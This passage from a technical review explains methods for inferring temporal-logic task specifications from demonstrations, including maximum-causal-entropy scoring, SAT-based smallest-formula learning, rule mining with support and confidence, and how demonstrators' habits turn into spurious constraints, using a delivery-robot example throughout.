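The sampler drew 10,000 samples, 100 of them as a warm-up. The result is a list of distinct formulas with estimated probabilities, so the learner can report both the most probable formula and its uncertainty about the rest. A formula with a true probability well below one in 10,000 will usually be missing from the list. Inference on two of the simulated tasks took 10 minutes with five demonstrations and 90 minutes with fifty. The same sampler works with either likelihood, and in a simulated waypoint task the complexity-based one was better at recovering the whole specification.

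### Searching a lattice of implications

The maximum-entropy score takes more computation. Checking whether a trace satisfies a formula is quick, but computing ρ means adding up the probabilities of all the ways random actions could satisfy it. This problem is #P-complete in general, which makes it at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore look for the best formula while computing ρ as few times as possible.

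A stricter formula cannot have a higher random satisfaction rate ρ. If φ′ implies φ, every trace that satisfies φ′ also satisfies φ, so ρ(φ′) ≤ ρ(φ). If the same demonstrations satisfy both formulas, s is equal and the stricter formula scores at least as high. In any sequence of formulas where each implies the next, the learner therefore needs to compute ρ only for the strictest formula in each group that fits the same number of demonstrations. With five demonstrations, there are at most six such groups (zero to five satisfied), however long the sequence is.

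Most collections of formulas branch, so the method arranges them in a lattice. At the bottom is *false*, which implies everything, and at the top is *true*, which everything implies. Arrows run from each formula to weaker ones that it implies. The search goes through the lattice level by level from the bottom:

1. Count the demonstrations that satisfy the current formula.
2. If a formula directly below it satisfies the same number, skip the current one, because the stricter formula scores at least as well.
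3. Otherwise compute ρ and the score, and keep the formula if it is the best so far.

In the storeroom example, all five runs satisfy both F delivered ∧ G ¬r and F delivered, so the search computes ρ for the first and skips the second. With a uniform prior, it therefore prefers the ban whether a is 50% or 99%. At 99%, the runs provide almost no evidence for the ban, with likelihood odds of only 1.05 to 1, but a search that returns only one formula discards that information. To use it, the learner would have to report the odds or use a prior that favours weaker formulas. Such a prior would invalidate the skipping rule, because a weaker formula could then score higher than the stricter one.

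### The wet-recharge test

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested the search in their grid world, using the 930 candidate formulas from their past-time grammar. The robot already had the rules about lava and recharging, and the task was to infer the missing rule, "do not recharge while wet", from five demonstrations.

A logic solver worked out which candidates imply which, a step that needs no repetition when the layout changes. To compute ρ exactly, they encoded the environment and each formula in a compressed graph, where counting the successful action sequences is easy. The search computed 172 rates, about 18% of what a full enumeration would need, and took about 95 seconds in all. It returned

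H ((yellow ∧ P blue) → (¬blue S brown)),

which means that whenever the robot is on a recharging tile and has been in the water, it has not been in the water since it last visited a drying tile. This is exactly the intended rule.

At least one of the five demonstrations must have included entering the water, the circumstance that the returned rule is about. H ¬blue, "never enter the water", is also a candidate, and it implies the returned rule. If all five runs had avoided the water, H ¬blue would have fitted them just as well with a lower random satisfaction rate, and the search would have preferred it.

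The test shows that the score can pick out a history-dependent rule from hundreds of alternatives. But the test covers only one rule in one small grid, with the other two rules supplied in advance and the correct answer among the candidates.

### When the environment is random

The closed form has a flaw that appears when the environment is unpredictable. Suppose a robot can reach the recipient through either of two doors but has time to try only one. The main door's lock responds 90% of the time, and the side door's lock 10% of the time. A robot choosing at random gets in 50% of the time. Suppose the demonstrator gets in 80% of the time.

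| Outcome | Random agent | Maximum entropy | Maximum causal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| main door, gets in | 0.450 | 0.720 | 0.7875 |
| main door, locked out | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.0875 |
| side door, gets in | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.0125 |
| side door, locked out | 0.450 | 0.180 | 0.1125 |

In the maximum-entropy column, the main door opens on 97% of attempts (0.72 out of 0.74) and the side door on 31%. The method scales up the probability of every success, including those that depend on luck, as if the locks worked better for a demonstrator who wants to get in. This happens because, as *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024) explains, the highest-entropy distribution over whole paths in a random environment may not factor into the agent's choices and the environment's fixed responses.

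The remedy is the principle of maximum causal entropy, which Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey introduced in 2010. It maximises the entropy of the agent's actions alone, and each action may depend only on past states (*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, 2026). The locks keep their true rates, and the demonstrator must choose the main door 87.5% of the time to reach an 80% success rate.

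The correction matters most for failed demonstrations. Under the older model, a run that ends in front of the locked main door is less likely for someone trying to get in than for a random agent (0.02 against 0.05), so it counts as evidence against the goal, even though choosing the main door was the best way to get in. Under the causal model, the same run is more likely for someone with the goal than for a random agent (0.0875 against 0.05).

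Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, adapted the principle to task specifications. They compute the demonstrator's policy backwards from the end of the run, where ξ is now the run so far:

- At the end, the value V(ξ) is λ if the run satisfies φ and 0 if it does not.
- Before that, the value Q(ξ, a) of an action a is the average of V over the states that may follow.
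- The value of a decision point is V(ξ) = ln Σₐ exp Q(ξ, a), summed over the available actions.
- The agent chooses action a with probability exp(Q(ξ, a) − V(ξ)).

The number λ measures how rational the agent is. At λ = 0 the agent acts at random, and as λ grows its policy approaches the best possible one. A binary search finds the λ at which the agent's success rate equals the demonstrator's. In the two-door example, this λ is about 2.43.

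One test compared the two models on a single failed run, in which an agent in a grid tried to reach a recharging tile while avoiding lava, with a chance of slipping at each step. The causal model made the actual task more than three times as likely as either half of it or the formula *true*, which every run satisfies. The older model ranked *true* first, the two halves next, and the actual task last.

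### Compressing the tree of possible runs

The backward computation goes through every possible run. With four actions, two possible outcomes per action and ten steps, there are 8¹⁰ runs, or about a billion. Most of them differ in ways that do not matter. Once a robot has broken a ban, for instance, its later choices cannot change the verdict.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia compress the tree into a decision diagram by merging identical subtrees and removing any decision whose branches all lead to the same subtree. The computation has to account for the removed decisions, because a choice among m equally good actions adds ln m to the value. They also write each action as a string of bits and each random outcome as a series of coin flips, so that a slip with probability 1/32 is five heads in a row. This turns the tree into a binary decision diagram, for which fast software already exists.

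The diagram needs to keep only the robot's present state and what a monitor for the formula must store about the past, such as whether the robot is wet. Its size therefore grows at most linearly with the length of the run, whereas the tree grows exponentially. In a ten-step version of the wet-recharge task, the diagram for the full specification had 577 nodes and took 1.6 seconds to build.

The six demonstrations for this version were unlabeled, and one failed because the agent kept slipping and could not get dry in time. Each score is the natural logarithm of a formula's likelihood relative to that of *true*.

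| Specification | Score |
|---|---|
| *true* | 0 |
| avoid lava | −22 |
| recharge | 5 |
| do not recharge while wet | −10 |
| avoid lava and recharge | 4 |
| avoid lava and do not recharge while wet | −2 |
| recharge and do not recharge while wet | 15 |
| all three | 27 |

The full specification is about 160,000 times as likely as the runner-up, despite the failed run. "Avoid lava" scores low even though no run is reported to have touched lava. Under the older model, a ban that every run obeys can never score below *true*. The score is probably low because an agent whose only task is to avoid lava would keep well away from it, while these demonstrators had to go near it to recharge. The causal likelihood depends on how carefully the demonstrator kept a rule as well as whether they kept it. A robot that repeatedly drives past the open storeroom door on a slippery floor is therefore weak evidence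 for a ban on entering, and may even be evidence against one.

The lattice search no longer works, because a stricter formula can now score lower than a weaker one that fits the same runs. Adding one clause at a time is also unreliable, since a learner that started from *true* would reject the lava ban if that clause were added alone. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia scored only eight hand-picked formulas and left open how to select candidates. They also consider good priors essential to avoid overfitting.

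The model of the demonstrator also has limits. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for numerical rewards, inference with maximum causal entropy tolerates a wrong value for the weight corresponding to λ, but no other error about how the demonstrator behaves. If a courier prefers short routes, the model makes an error it does not tolerate, because it rewards only success by the end of the run. Methods that infer forbidden states for reward-seeking agents also retain the bias towards strictness. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they add forbidden states one by one because each addition raises the likelihood of the demonstrations.

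### Extending the search to automata

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, address the open question of which candidates to score. Their algorithm, DISS, can search among all finite automata over a set of propositions, with no template and no list of implications. It tries to minimise

size(φ) + θ · surprise(φ),

where size is the number of bits needed to write down the automaton, surprise is −ln P(D | φ) under the causal model, and θ sets their relative weight. DISS makes up labelled examples as it goes along, and each round has four steps:

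1. Find small automata that agree with all the labels so far (none at the start), and draw one of them, favouring the smallest.
2. Compute the causal policy for that automaton and find a step where the demonstration is surprising.
3. Sample a path that follows the demonstration up to that step and then departs from it, and give this path the opposite label to the automaton's verdict.
4. Keep the new automaton if it improves the total, and occasionally even if it does not. Every ten rounds, go back to one of the best found so far.

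In the third step, DISS must decide whether to label a departure good or bad. To do this, it compares the probability of departing at a given point just before and just after each action the demonstrator took. If the actions made the departure less likely, lowering the value of departing makes the demonstration less surprising, so DISS takes a departing path that the automaton accepts and labels it unacceptable. The printed rule for choosing the point has a minus sign that makes it favour the least informative points, the reverse of the accompanying example.

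In that example, an agent slips into the water, visits a drying tile and then heads for a recharging tile. If the task were only to recharge and avoid lava, the detour would be surprising, because a more direct route was available. DISS labels the direct route unacceptable, and the smallest automata that reject it include one that requires drying off first. The conjectured example substitutes for the negative examples that demonstrators rarely supply, but it is only as reliable as the model of the demonstrator used to produce it.

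In one experiment, DISS received two complete runs and no prior rules. In another, it received one truncated run and the rules about lava and recharging. DISS found more probable automata in fewer rounds than two baselines, one that tried automata in order of size and one that chose departure points at random. With the truncated run, it needed fewer than six rounds. In both experiments, the best automaton required the agent to dry off between the water and the recharging tile. However, the grid had only a few colours, and the experimenters simplified the traces by removing white tiles and merging repeated colours.

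DISS can use a truncated run because the causal likelihood is a product of the probabilities of each action, and the product can stop where the recording stops. Truncated recordings are therefore informative in a way they are not under pure logic, since the goal F r becomes more probable with each step towards the storeroom and less probable with each step away.

The automata differed from the true task in what they allowed after the agent recharged. In that grid, with planning limited to 15 steps, these differences hardly affected what an agent would do, and some automata had exactly the same score. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* calls this a fundamental limit of demonstrations, because only strong prior assumptions or other information could tell such tasks apart.

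A storeroom far from every delivery route is such a case. Surprise is almost equal with and without the ban, so DISS would leave the ban out because the automaton for delivery alone is smaller. The lattice search would include the ban.

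## Searching for the smallest, tightest or most frequent rule

Some methods need neither a model of the demonstrator nor probabilities over formulas. Most come from research on software verification, and they search for a formula that fits the recordings and is best by one simple standard. The standard may be the formula's size, the number of traces it allows or how often it holds. These standards give very different results on the five deliveries.

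### The smallest formula

Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, describe an algorithm that finds the smallest LTL formula that is true of every acceptable run and no unacceptable one. They believe it was the first to cover all of LTL without templates from the user. The algorithm uses a SAT solver, a program that finds values for yes-or-no variables that meet a set of constraints, or determines that none exist.

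The size of a formula here is the number of its distinct subformulas. G ¬storeroom has size 3 because it contains *storeroom*, ¬storeroom and the whole formula. The algorithm uses the solver to check whether any formula of size 1 fits the examples, then size 2, and so on until it finds one.

For each size n, the constraints describe an unknown formula with n numbered nodes, where each node may apply only to lower-numbered nodes. Some variables record each node's label (a proposition or an operator), and others record which nodes it applies to. For each node and each step of each example run, another variable records whether the node's part of the formula holds at that step. Constraints make these values follow the meanings of the operators, so a "not" node, for example, always has the opposite value to the node it applies to. The last node, which stands for the whole formula, must hold at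 step 0 of every accepted run and fail at step 0 of every rejected one.

For the rejected run {charged}, {storeroom}, {charged, delivered}, the formula G ¬storeroom gives these values:

| Node | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: storeroom | false | true | false |
| 2: ¬(node 1) | true | false | true |
| 3: G (node 2) | false | false | true |

Node 3 is false at step 0, as it should be for a rejected run. If no run has both labels, some formula fits, so the search ends. The search tries sizes in increasing order, so the first formula it finds is a smallest one. Neider and Gavran work with infinite traces that end in a repeating loop, but the same method applies to finished runs.

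Given only the five deliveries, the algorithm returns *true*. Removing the constant *true* from the language hardly helps, because the search then stops at size 2, where F delivered, F charged, ¬delivered, ¬storeroom and tautologies such as delivered → delivered all fit. Without a G in front, ¬storeroom requires only that the robot start outside the storeroom.

Adding the rejected run from the table rules out everything of size 2. At size 3, the solver may return G ¬storeroom, but several other formulas fit as well:

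- X ¬storeroom: the robot is outside the storeroom at the second step.
- charged → X charged: if the battery is charged at the start, it is still charged at the second step.
- F storeroom → storeroom: if the robot ever visits the storeroom, it starts there.

Adding two more rejected runs leaves only G ¬storeroom and its rewording ¬F storeroom at size 3. One run is {charged}, {charged}, {storeroom}, {charged, delivered}, and the other is {storeroom}, {charged}, {charged, delivered}. The result still omits the delivery goal, because a smallest formula contains only what it needs to separate the two sets of runs, and all three rejected runs delivered the parcel.

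Neider and Gavran set no preference among formulas of equal size, so which one the user sees depends on the solver's internal workings. Their program can also produce further formulas that fit. A user who asks for several will at least see that the examples don't determine a single formula.

### How hard the search is

The number of variables grows with the square of the formula's size and with the total length of the examples. Neider and Gavran tested the algorithm on 192 sets of random traces, labelled according to common specification patterns. It often ran out of time once the examples totalled more than about 2,000 steps, or 200 traces of ten steps each.

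Their second algorithm does not guarantee a smallest formula. It runs the first algorithm on small subsets, such as three accepted and three rejected runs, until every accepted run differs from every rejected run on at least one of the formulas found. A standard method then combines these formulas into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that classifies all the examples correctly. With subsets of that size, none of the 192 tests ran out of time, and they took 21 seconds on average. The results were on average 1.41 times as large as the smallest formulas, though about 70% were the same size.

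Better programming can speed up the search, but it probably cannot remove the difficulty. Mascle and colleagues proved the problem NP-complete for most simple fragments of LTL. They trace the difficulty to four pairs of operators: X with "and", X with "or", F with "and", and G with "or". There are 32 ways to choose operators from F, G, X, "and" and "or". When the set of possible events is fixed, the problem is NP-complete for the 19 choices that include at least one of these pairs, and the other 13 have fast algorithms.

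Ordinary goals and bans both fall in the hard fragments. Each step has exactly one label, such as the room the robot is in. Visiting the kitchen and then the office is written F (kitchen ∧ F office), which uses F with "and". If the building has only a kitchen, an office and a storeroom, avoiding the storeroom is written G (kitchen ∨ office), which uses G with "or". Both fragments are hard even with only three labels.

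Finding the shortest formula with F and "or" is easy when the number of rooms is fixed, but NP-complete when that number can grow with the problem. Suppose each accepted run visits some of the rooms and the only rejected run stays in the corridor. A formula such as F (room 2 ∨ room 5) separates them if every accepted run visits at least one of the listed rooms, so the learner needs the shortest such list. This is the hitting set problem, which is NP-complete.

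Trying every formula in turn is practical only for very small formulas. For three labels, Mascle and colleagues' bound on the number of formulas with up to six symbols is already about a billion. Several newer tools therefore give up minimality for speed. According to Neider and Roy, Scarlet collects patterns of events in a particular order, such as F (q ∧ F r), then looks for a combination that fits the examples. Another learner splits large sets of examples into parts and searches these in parallel on graphics processors. Neural network methods can handle large, noisy sets of examples, but they cannot guarantee that the resulting formula fits them.

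### Allowing for errors in the data

A single wrong label can force an exact learner to return a larger formula or a false one. Gaglione and colleagues, whose work Neider and Roy describe, handle this with a MaxSAT solver, which must satisfy all hard constraints and satisfies as many soft ones as it can. The rules of LTL syntax are hard constraints, so the result is always a proper formula, while the example labels are soft constraints. In a version with a threshold, the user sets the share of examples the formula may misclassify, and the learner looks for the smallest formula within that limit.

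The tolerance can make the learner ignore the only evidence for a constraint. For the five deliveries and the one rejected run through the storeroom, the formula *true* misclassifies one example in six, or 17%. With a tolerance of 25%, the learner therefore returns *true* and treats the rejected run as a labelling error.

Fahim and colleagues use the groups of similar traces described earlier to allow for errors inside the traces. Each possible version of a recording has a variable that switches it on or off. The formula must correctly classify every version that is on, and each recording with no version switched on adds a penalty. The groups grow quickly with the number of errors allowed. The fifth delivery has five steps and three propositions, so it has 16 versions if at most one truth value may be wrong and 1,941 if up to four may be.

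In the main test, the true rule for an air-conditioning system was G ((hot ∧ occupied) → X cooling), which requires cooling at the step after a room is both hot and occupied. In three of four tests with damaged traces, the method returned G (cooling → occupied). This formula forbids cooling an empty room, which the true rule allows, and doesn't require cooling a hot, occupied room.

Fahim and colleagues acknowledge that the implication runs the wrong way, but they consider the result closer to the truth than the existing method's formulas, such as X hot. They judged closeness by reading the formulas and leave a proper measure of distance for later work. The user could also help their learner by listing propositions that had to appear in the formula. The learner took up to 73 seconds per test, compared with about 8 for the existing method.

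Their tests on six standard patterns included an unconditional ban, G ¬p, and an unconditional goal, F p. Their method returned ¬p for the ban and p for the goal. In the storeroom example, "never enter" would become "do not start there", and "visit at some point" would become "start there". They call their results preliminary.

### Searching for a goal and a constraint separately

In *Mining Beyond the Bools*, Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (2026) start from recordings of numbers, such as a player's coordinates in a game, instead of ready-made propositions. Their program first works out how each number changes between steps, for example that a coordinate goes up or down by 1. It then compares the recorded values with one another to produce propositions such as "the player's position equals the goal's position", which an existing miner can use like any others.

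The smallest single formula that separated successful runs of a game from failed ones was often just the goal. In FrozenLake, where a player must cross a grid without falling into a hole, reaching the goal is enough to distinguish a win from a loss. But a program built to satisfy that formula has no instruction to avoid holes. The method therefore searches separately for the smallest separating formulas of the forms F ψ and G φ, then joins the two with "and".

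This split guarantees a place for a constraint, but the constraint may be wrong. From two successful and two failed runs, the program inferred the right goal together with the rule "never move up", which fitted perfectly because both failed runs had included a move up and neither successful run had. A player built from this specification went straight down into a hole. Adding that failure to the examples produced the rule "avoid holes 0 and 1", and a fall into hole 2 then led to the correct rule. The method can correct itself this way because failures in a game do little harm. The split also causes a problem for tasks with no constraint, since the second search will still accept any G formula that happens to separate the successful runs from the failed ones.

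On 50 new FrozenLake boards, players built from 12 successful and 12 failed runs won every game. Three methods that imitate the demonstrator's moves won at most 42, even with 1,000 successful runs. These methods received no failed runs, but they were given the available moves.

Varied examples mattered more in CliffWalking, a game in which the player must walk around a cliff. The method won all 50 test games after training on boards with different cliffs, but only 17 after training on a single board. The cliff on that board was one row high, and the mined rule kept the player out of that row except at its two ends. This rule was correct for the training board but did not protect the player from a higher cliff.

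### The tightest formula

Roy and colleagues learn from acceptable runs alone and prefer strict formulas to small ones. The user sets a size limit, and the learner returns a language-minimal formula within it. This formula accepts every demonstration, and no other formula within the limit that does so allows strictly fewer traces. Avellaneda and Petrenko had proposed the same standard for automata in 2018.

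The main algorithm keeps a current formula and a list of traces to reject:

1. Start with *true* as the current formula and an empty list.
2. Ask a solver for a formula within the size limit that accepts every demonstration, rejects everything on the list and rejects at least one trace that the current formula accepts.
3. If the new formula implies the current one, it is stricter, so make it the current formula.
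4. Otherwise, find a trace that the new formula accepts and the current one rejects, and add it to the list. The solver cannot propose that new formula again.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the solver finds nothing, then return the current formula.

For step 4, the published pseudocode instead describes a trace that the current formula accepts and the new one rejects. Such a trace would not exclude the new formula, and the proof of correctness depends on the version given here.

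Suppose that n = 3 and the solver first proposes F delivered. This implies *true*, so it becomes the current formula. The solver then proposes G ¬storeroom, which does not imply F delivered, because a trace with a single empty step satisfies G ¬storeroom but violates F delivered. The learner adds that trace to the list, which excludes G ¬storeroom for the rest of the search. The learner may next adopt and return G F delivered, which requires the parcel to have arrived by the last step of a finished run.

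If the solver had proposed G ¬storeroom first, the algorithm would have returned the ban without a delivery goal, because no fitting formula of size 3 is stricter. Both results are language-minimal and neither implies the other, but the algorithm returns only one. Roy and colleagues leave finding all such formulas for future work.

With n = 6, the formula F delivered ∧ G ¬storeroom is within the limit, but the learner would not return it even if it were the true specification, because G (F delivered ∧ ¬storeroom) has the same size, fits the same five runs and is stricter. The stricter formula also requires *delivered* to hold at the last step, which makes no practical difference here, since a delivered parcel stays delivered. But if every demonstrator who had to visit the kitchen happened to finish there, the learner would choose "finish in the kitchen" over "visit the kitchen" whenever the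 size limit allowed it.

The guarantee therefore covers how closely the formula fits the demonstrations, not whether it matches the true specification. By Gold's theorem, no learner can be guaranteed to find the true formula in every case from acceptable runs alone. The size limit controls how far the formula can generalise, but it cannot be chosen from the demonstrations.

Even the limited guarantee takes a lot of computation. To be sure of finding every difference between two formulas of size 3, the solver may need to consider traces of up to 65,536 steps. For size 10, the bound is 2²⁰⁴⁸ steps. In their experiments, Roy and colleagues considered traces of at most eight steps, which gives up the guarantee. They generated 10,000 acceptable traces from each of 12 common formulas and limited the learned formulas to size 10. In five cases, the learned formula was at least as strict as the true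 one. In the other seven, it allowed something that the true formula forbids, despite the method's preference for strictness.

Automata are easier to compare, because any two different automata with at most n states give different results on some trace of at most n² steps. This allowed Roy and colleagues to give an exact algorithm for automata whose constraints stay manageable. On 28 random automata, it took about as long as Avellaneda and Petrenko's earlier method but needed about a seventh as many rounds.

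They also applied the formula learner to 10,000 recordings of a simulated drone. One result was that the drone either glides throughout a flight or never glides, and another was that it changes its roll angle whenever it changes its yaw angle. Both may accurately describe how the drone flew, but neither is necessarily a requirement.

### Rules that hold often enough

Software logs can contain millions of events and a few bugs, so many miners look for a large number of small rules instead of one formula for everything. The user supplies a template with gaps, such as G (x → F y), which requires every x to be followed by a y. A miner such as Texada fills the gaps with every combination of events from the log and checks each result. Neider and Roy also describe "sketches", in which a gap can stand for a missing operator or a whole subformula.

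An exact check would reject a real rule because of a single bug. Miners can avoid this by using two measures from data mining, support and confidence. For the template G (x → F y), support is the number of times x occurs and y follows. Confidence is the support divided by the number of times x occurs. The miner returns every rule that meets the user's minimum support and confidence.

Consider a ten-line log from the delivery robot:

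1. request
2. charge
3. deliver
4. request
5. deliver
6. request
7. charge
8. deliver
9. charge
10. request

There are six ways to fill the template with two different events.

| Rule | Times x occurs | Support | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| every request is followed by a delivery | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| every request is followed by a charge | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| every delivery is followed by a request | 3 | 3 | 100% |
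| every delivery is followed by a charge | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| every charge is followed by a request | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| every charge is followed by a delivery | 3 | 2 | 67% |

The first rule is presumably the one the robot's owner cares about, but its confidence is only 75% because the log ends just after a request. Three less plausible rules reach 100%, including one requiring customers to place a new request after every delivery. A threshold of 100% keeps those three and excludes the first. Lowering it to 75% recovers the first rule but adds a doubtful one about charging after requests. In a log this short, one unanswered request at the end can change which rules the miner returns.

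We can make the same counts for the five deliveries, treating them as complete runs with 18 steps in total. Each step at which the rule could have failed counts as one opportunity for the templates G ¬x and G (x → F y), while each run counts as one for F x.

| Rule | Opportunities | Support | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| F delivered | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| F charged | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| F storeroom | 5 | 0 | 0% |
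| G ¬storeroom | 18 | 18 | 100% |
| G ¬delivered | 18 | 13 | 72% |
| G (charged → F delivered) | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| G (delivered → F charged) | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| G (storeroom → F delivered) | 0 | 0 | undefined |

At a threshold of 90%, the miner returns the delivery goal, the charging goal, the storeroom ban and the rule that a delivery follows whenever the battery is charged. Unlike the tightest-formula learner with n = 3, it does not have to choose between the goal and the ban. But it returns bans only if the user includes the template G ¬x, and it then returns one for every event that never occurs.

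A minimum support of 1 removes rules whose trigger never occurred, such as the last one in the table. A miner that checks only whether the log satisfies a rule would keep them.

The results also depend on what counts as an opportunity. Counting by steps gives a ban on delivering the parcel a confidence of 72%, because most steps come before the delivery. Counting by runs reduces this to zero but leaves the storeroom ban at 100%. Under either count, support for the storeroom ban grows with every recording in which the robot doesn't visit the storeroom, even if it was never near the door. Counting only the steps at which the robot stood at the storeroom door and could have gone in would be more informative, but this requires a proposition for being at the door.

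## How incidental regularities become constraints

Every set of demonstrations contains regularities that nobody intended. A single demonstration of five subtasks puts each of the ten pairs in some order, so it fits ten ordering constraints even if the task has none. Coincidental regularities soon disappear as more demonstrations are added. Regularities that come from the demonstrator's habits last much longer, and if a habit has no exceptions, no number of demonstrations can distinguish it from a rule.

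### Coincidences and habits

Suppose the five subtasks can be done in any order and the demonstrator picks an order at random for each run. The chance that a given pair keeps the same order in all n demonstrations is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ = 2¹⁻ⁿ, because either order could repeat. Five subtasks form ten pairs, so the expected number of pairs that never change order is 10 × 2¹⁻ⁿ, which is 0.63 after five demonstrations and 0.02 after ten.

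A real ordering constraint makes coincidental orderings around it persist over more demonstrations. In a task with five waypoints, suppose 1, 3 and 5 must come in that order, while 2 and 4 may come at any time. If every permitted sequence is equally likely, waypoint 2 comes after waypoint 1 in three runs out of four, because three of its four possible places relative to 1, 3 and 5 are after 1. After five demonstrations, the expected number of the seven unconstrained pairs that have never changed order is 1.14. After ten, it is 0.23, which is more than ten times the number for a task with no ordering constraints.

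Habits are harder to detect. In one table-setting experiment, people could place the fork and spoon in either order, but they placed the fork first in 67 of 71 cases. At that rate, the chance of seeing no exception is 0.56 in ten demonstrations and about 0.05 in fifty.

| Demonstrations | Expected coincidences, no real ordering | Expected coincidences, three of five waypoints ordered | Chance that the 67-in-71 habit shows no exception |
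|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.63 | 1.14 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.00002 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| 50 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.055 |

People choosing at random would almost never put the fork first in 67 of 71 settings, so statistics can show that such a habit is not a coincidence, but not that the task requires it.

### Waypoints and table settings

Shah and colleagues tested their Bayesian method on a simulated agent that had to visit waypoints while avoiding five threats, which changed position with every demonstration. The three scenarios differed in how much of the waypoint order the true task specified.

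| Scenario | True ordering | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | four waypoints in one sequence | With enough demonstrations, the sets-of-chains prior recovered the exact specification. The forest prior still missed some orderings after 30. |
| 2 | waypoints 1, 3 and 5 in sequence, 2 and 4 at any time | From ten demonstrations on, both priors had the true formula among their five most probable. |
| 3 | none | From ten demonstrations on, both priors ranked the true formula first, but the forest prior gave more probability to formulas with extra orderings. |

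These results roughly match the arithmetic, assuming the agent chose evenly among the permitted orders. After ten demonstrations, a task without orderings should produce almost no coincidences, and a partly ordered task should still produce one occasionally.

The people who set tables behaved less randomly. Six participants gave 71 demonstrations with up to eight pieces: two plates, a bowl, a fork, a knife, a spoon, a glass and a mug. A motion-capture system tracked the pieces and the participants' wrists. The true specification has twelve clauses. One protects the centrepiece, eight require the pieces to be in place, and three require the large plate to be set down before the small plate and both plates before the bowl.

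With the sets-of-chains prior, the true formula was among the five most probable regardless of the number of demonstrations. The forest prior added orderings. Even with all 71 demonstrations, its most probable formula required the fork to come before the spoon, although four demonstrations had broken that ordering.

The regularity may be even weaker than those four exceptions suggest. A meal that needs only one of the two pieces cannot break the ordering, so the exceptions should be counted only against meals that needed both. If there were 40 such meals, for example, people would have followed the supposed rule in 90% of them, compared with 94% of all 71.

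The error is also hard to detect from the measure of success. Shah and colleagues report over 90% similarity between inferred and true specifications, where similarity is the number of clauses two formulas share divided by the number of distinct clauses across both. A formula with all twelve true clauses and the false ordering scores 12/13, or 92%. A formula that omits only the clause protecting the centrepiece makes a very different mistake but also scores 92% (11/12).

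### Does the printed penalty allow this result?

It is not obvious how a formula that four demonstrations violate could rank highest. The complexity-based likelihood gives a weight of 2ᴺ to a demonstration that satisfies a formula with N clauses, and ε to one that violates it. With one condition and eight subtasks, the printed definition gives ε = 4 × log 2 × 37, or about 102.6.

We can compare the twelve true clauses with the same twelve plus "fork before spoon", assuming that all 71 runs fit the twelve. The extra clause doubles the weight of 67 runs, which multiplies the product of the weights by 2⁶⁷. The weight of each of the other four runs falls from 2¹², or 4,096, to 102.6, and together these four reductions divide the product by about 2.5 million. The gain is far larger than the loss, so the printed value, taken literally, favours the false ordering.

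But the literal value of 102.6 makes little sense. A formula with six clauses gives a fitting run a weight of only 64, so a run that breaks the formula would count in the formula's favour. If 102.6 is instead a penalty on the log-likelihood, the 67 fitting runs add about 46 and the four exceptions subtract about 444, far more than the prior could offset.

Shah and colleagues meant one violation to cancel four fitting demonstrations. For the single clause, four exceptions would then cancel sixteen fitting runs, leaving 51 that support the ordering. The reported result therefore agrees with their stated aim and with the literal value, but not with the logarithmic reading. The wrong formula could also have come from the printed likelihood for a whole collection, which multiplies in the prior once for every demonstration, or from a sampler that had not run long enough. The published description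 does not establish which of these, if any, was the cause.

### When an extra ordering does harm

Shah and colleagues write that extra ordering constraints "over-constrain the problem, but do not induce incorrect behaviors". This is correct for any run that satisfies the inferred formula, but such a run may not exist.

Suppose the delivery robot happens to charge its battery before collecting the parcel in every demonstration, and the learner adds ¬collected U charged. The robot then moves to a building where the charging bay is locked and the pass that opens it is attached to the parcel. If the battery starts low, the robot can still do the true task easily by collecting the parcel, charging and then delivering. But the inferred formula forbids it to collect the parcel until it has charged, which it cannot do without the pass. No run satisfies the formula, so a planner will report that the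 task is impossible.

A false ordering can also conflict with a real one that someone adds later. If a restaurant wants the spoon placed before the fork, combining this rule with the inferred "fork before spoon" leaves only runs in which both pieces reach their places at the same step, which a one-armed robot cannot do.

An extra ordering in the formula does more direct harm when the formula is used to judge runs than when it guides them, because it then rejects acceptable runs. Shah and colleagues saw signs of this in their third test, where they inferred the objectives of simulated air-combat missions from 24 expert-labelled exercises. The forest prior classified missions less accurately than the sets-of-chains prior. They suggest that its preference for longer chains made it reject more of the successful missions.

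The missions also produced spurious goals. One objective was to lose no more than 25% of friendly aircraft. The most probable formula for it correctly limited losses, but it also required that 75% of the enemy fighters be shot down and that the strike aircraft reach their target phase and release their weapons. Shah and colleagues explain that these events often accompanied success. A mission that turned back early without losing any aircraft would violate the formula even though it met the objective. For the objective of destroying a target, the formula required shooting down every enemy aircraft, a requirement they call seemingly unnecessary.

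Despite these errors, both formulas had high F1 scores, which combine precision and recall in a number between 0 and 1: 0.959 for limiting losses and 0.918 for destroying the target. These scores come from the same 24 exercises the learner used, in which the spurious goals usually accompanied success.

### Adding bans one at a time

Like ordering habits, places the demonstrators never visited can give rise to spurious constraints, because they can be inferred to be forbidden. A well-known method from Scobee and Sastry (2019), *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, makes this step explicit. It starts with a model of the environment and a known reward, such as a preference for short routes, then looks for the constraints that best explain why the demonstrators did not simply maximise this reward.

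In an environment without random outcomes, they assume that the demonstrator produces a trajectory ξ, a sequence of states and actions, with probability

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z,

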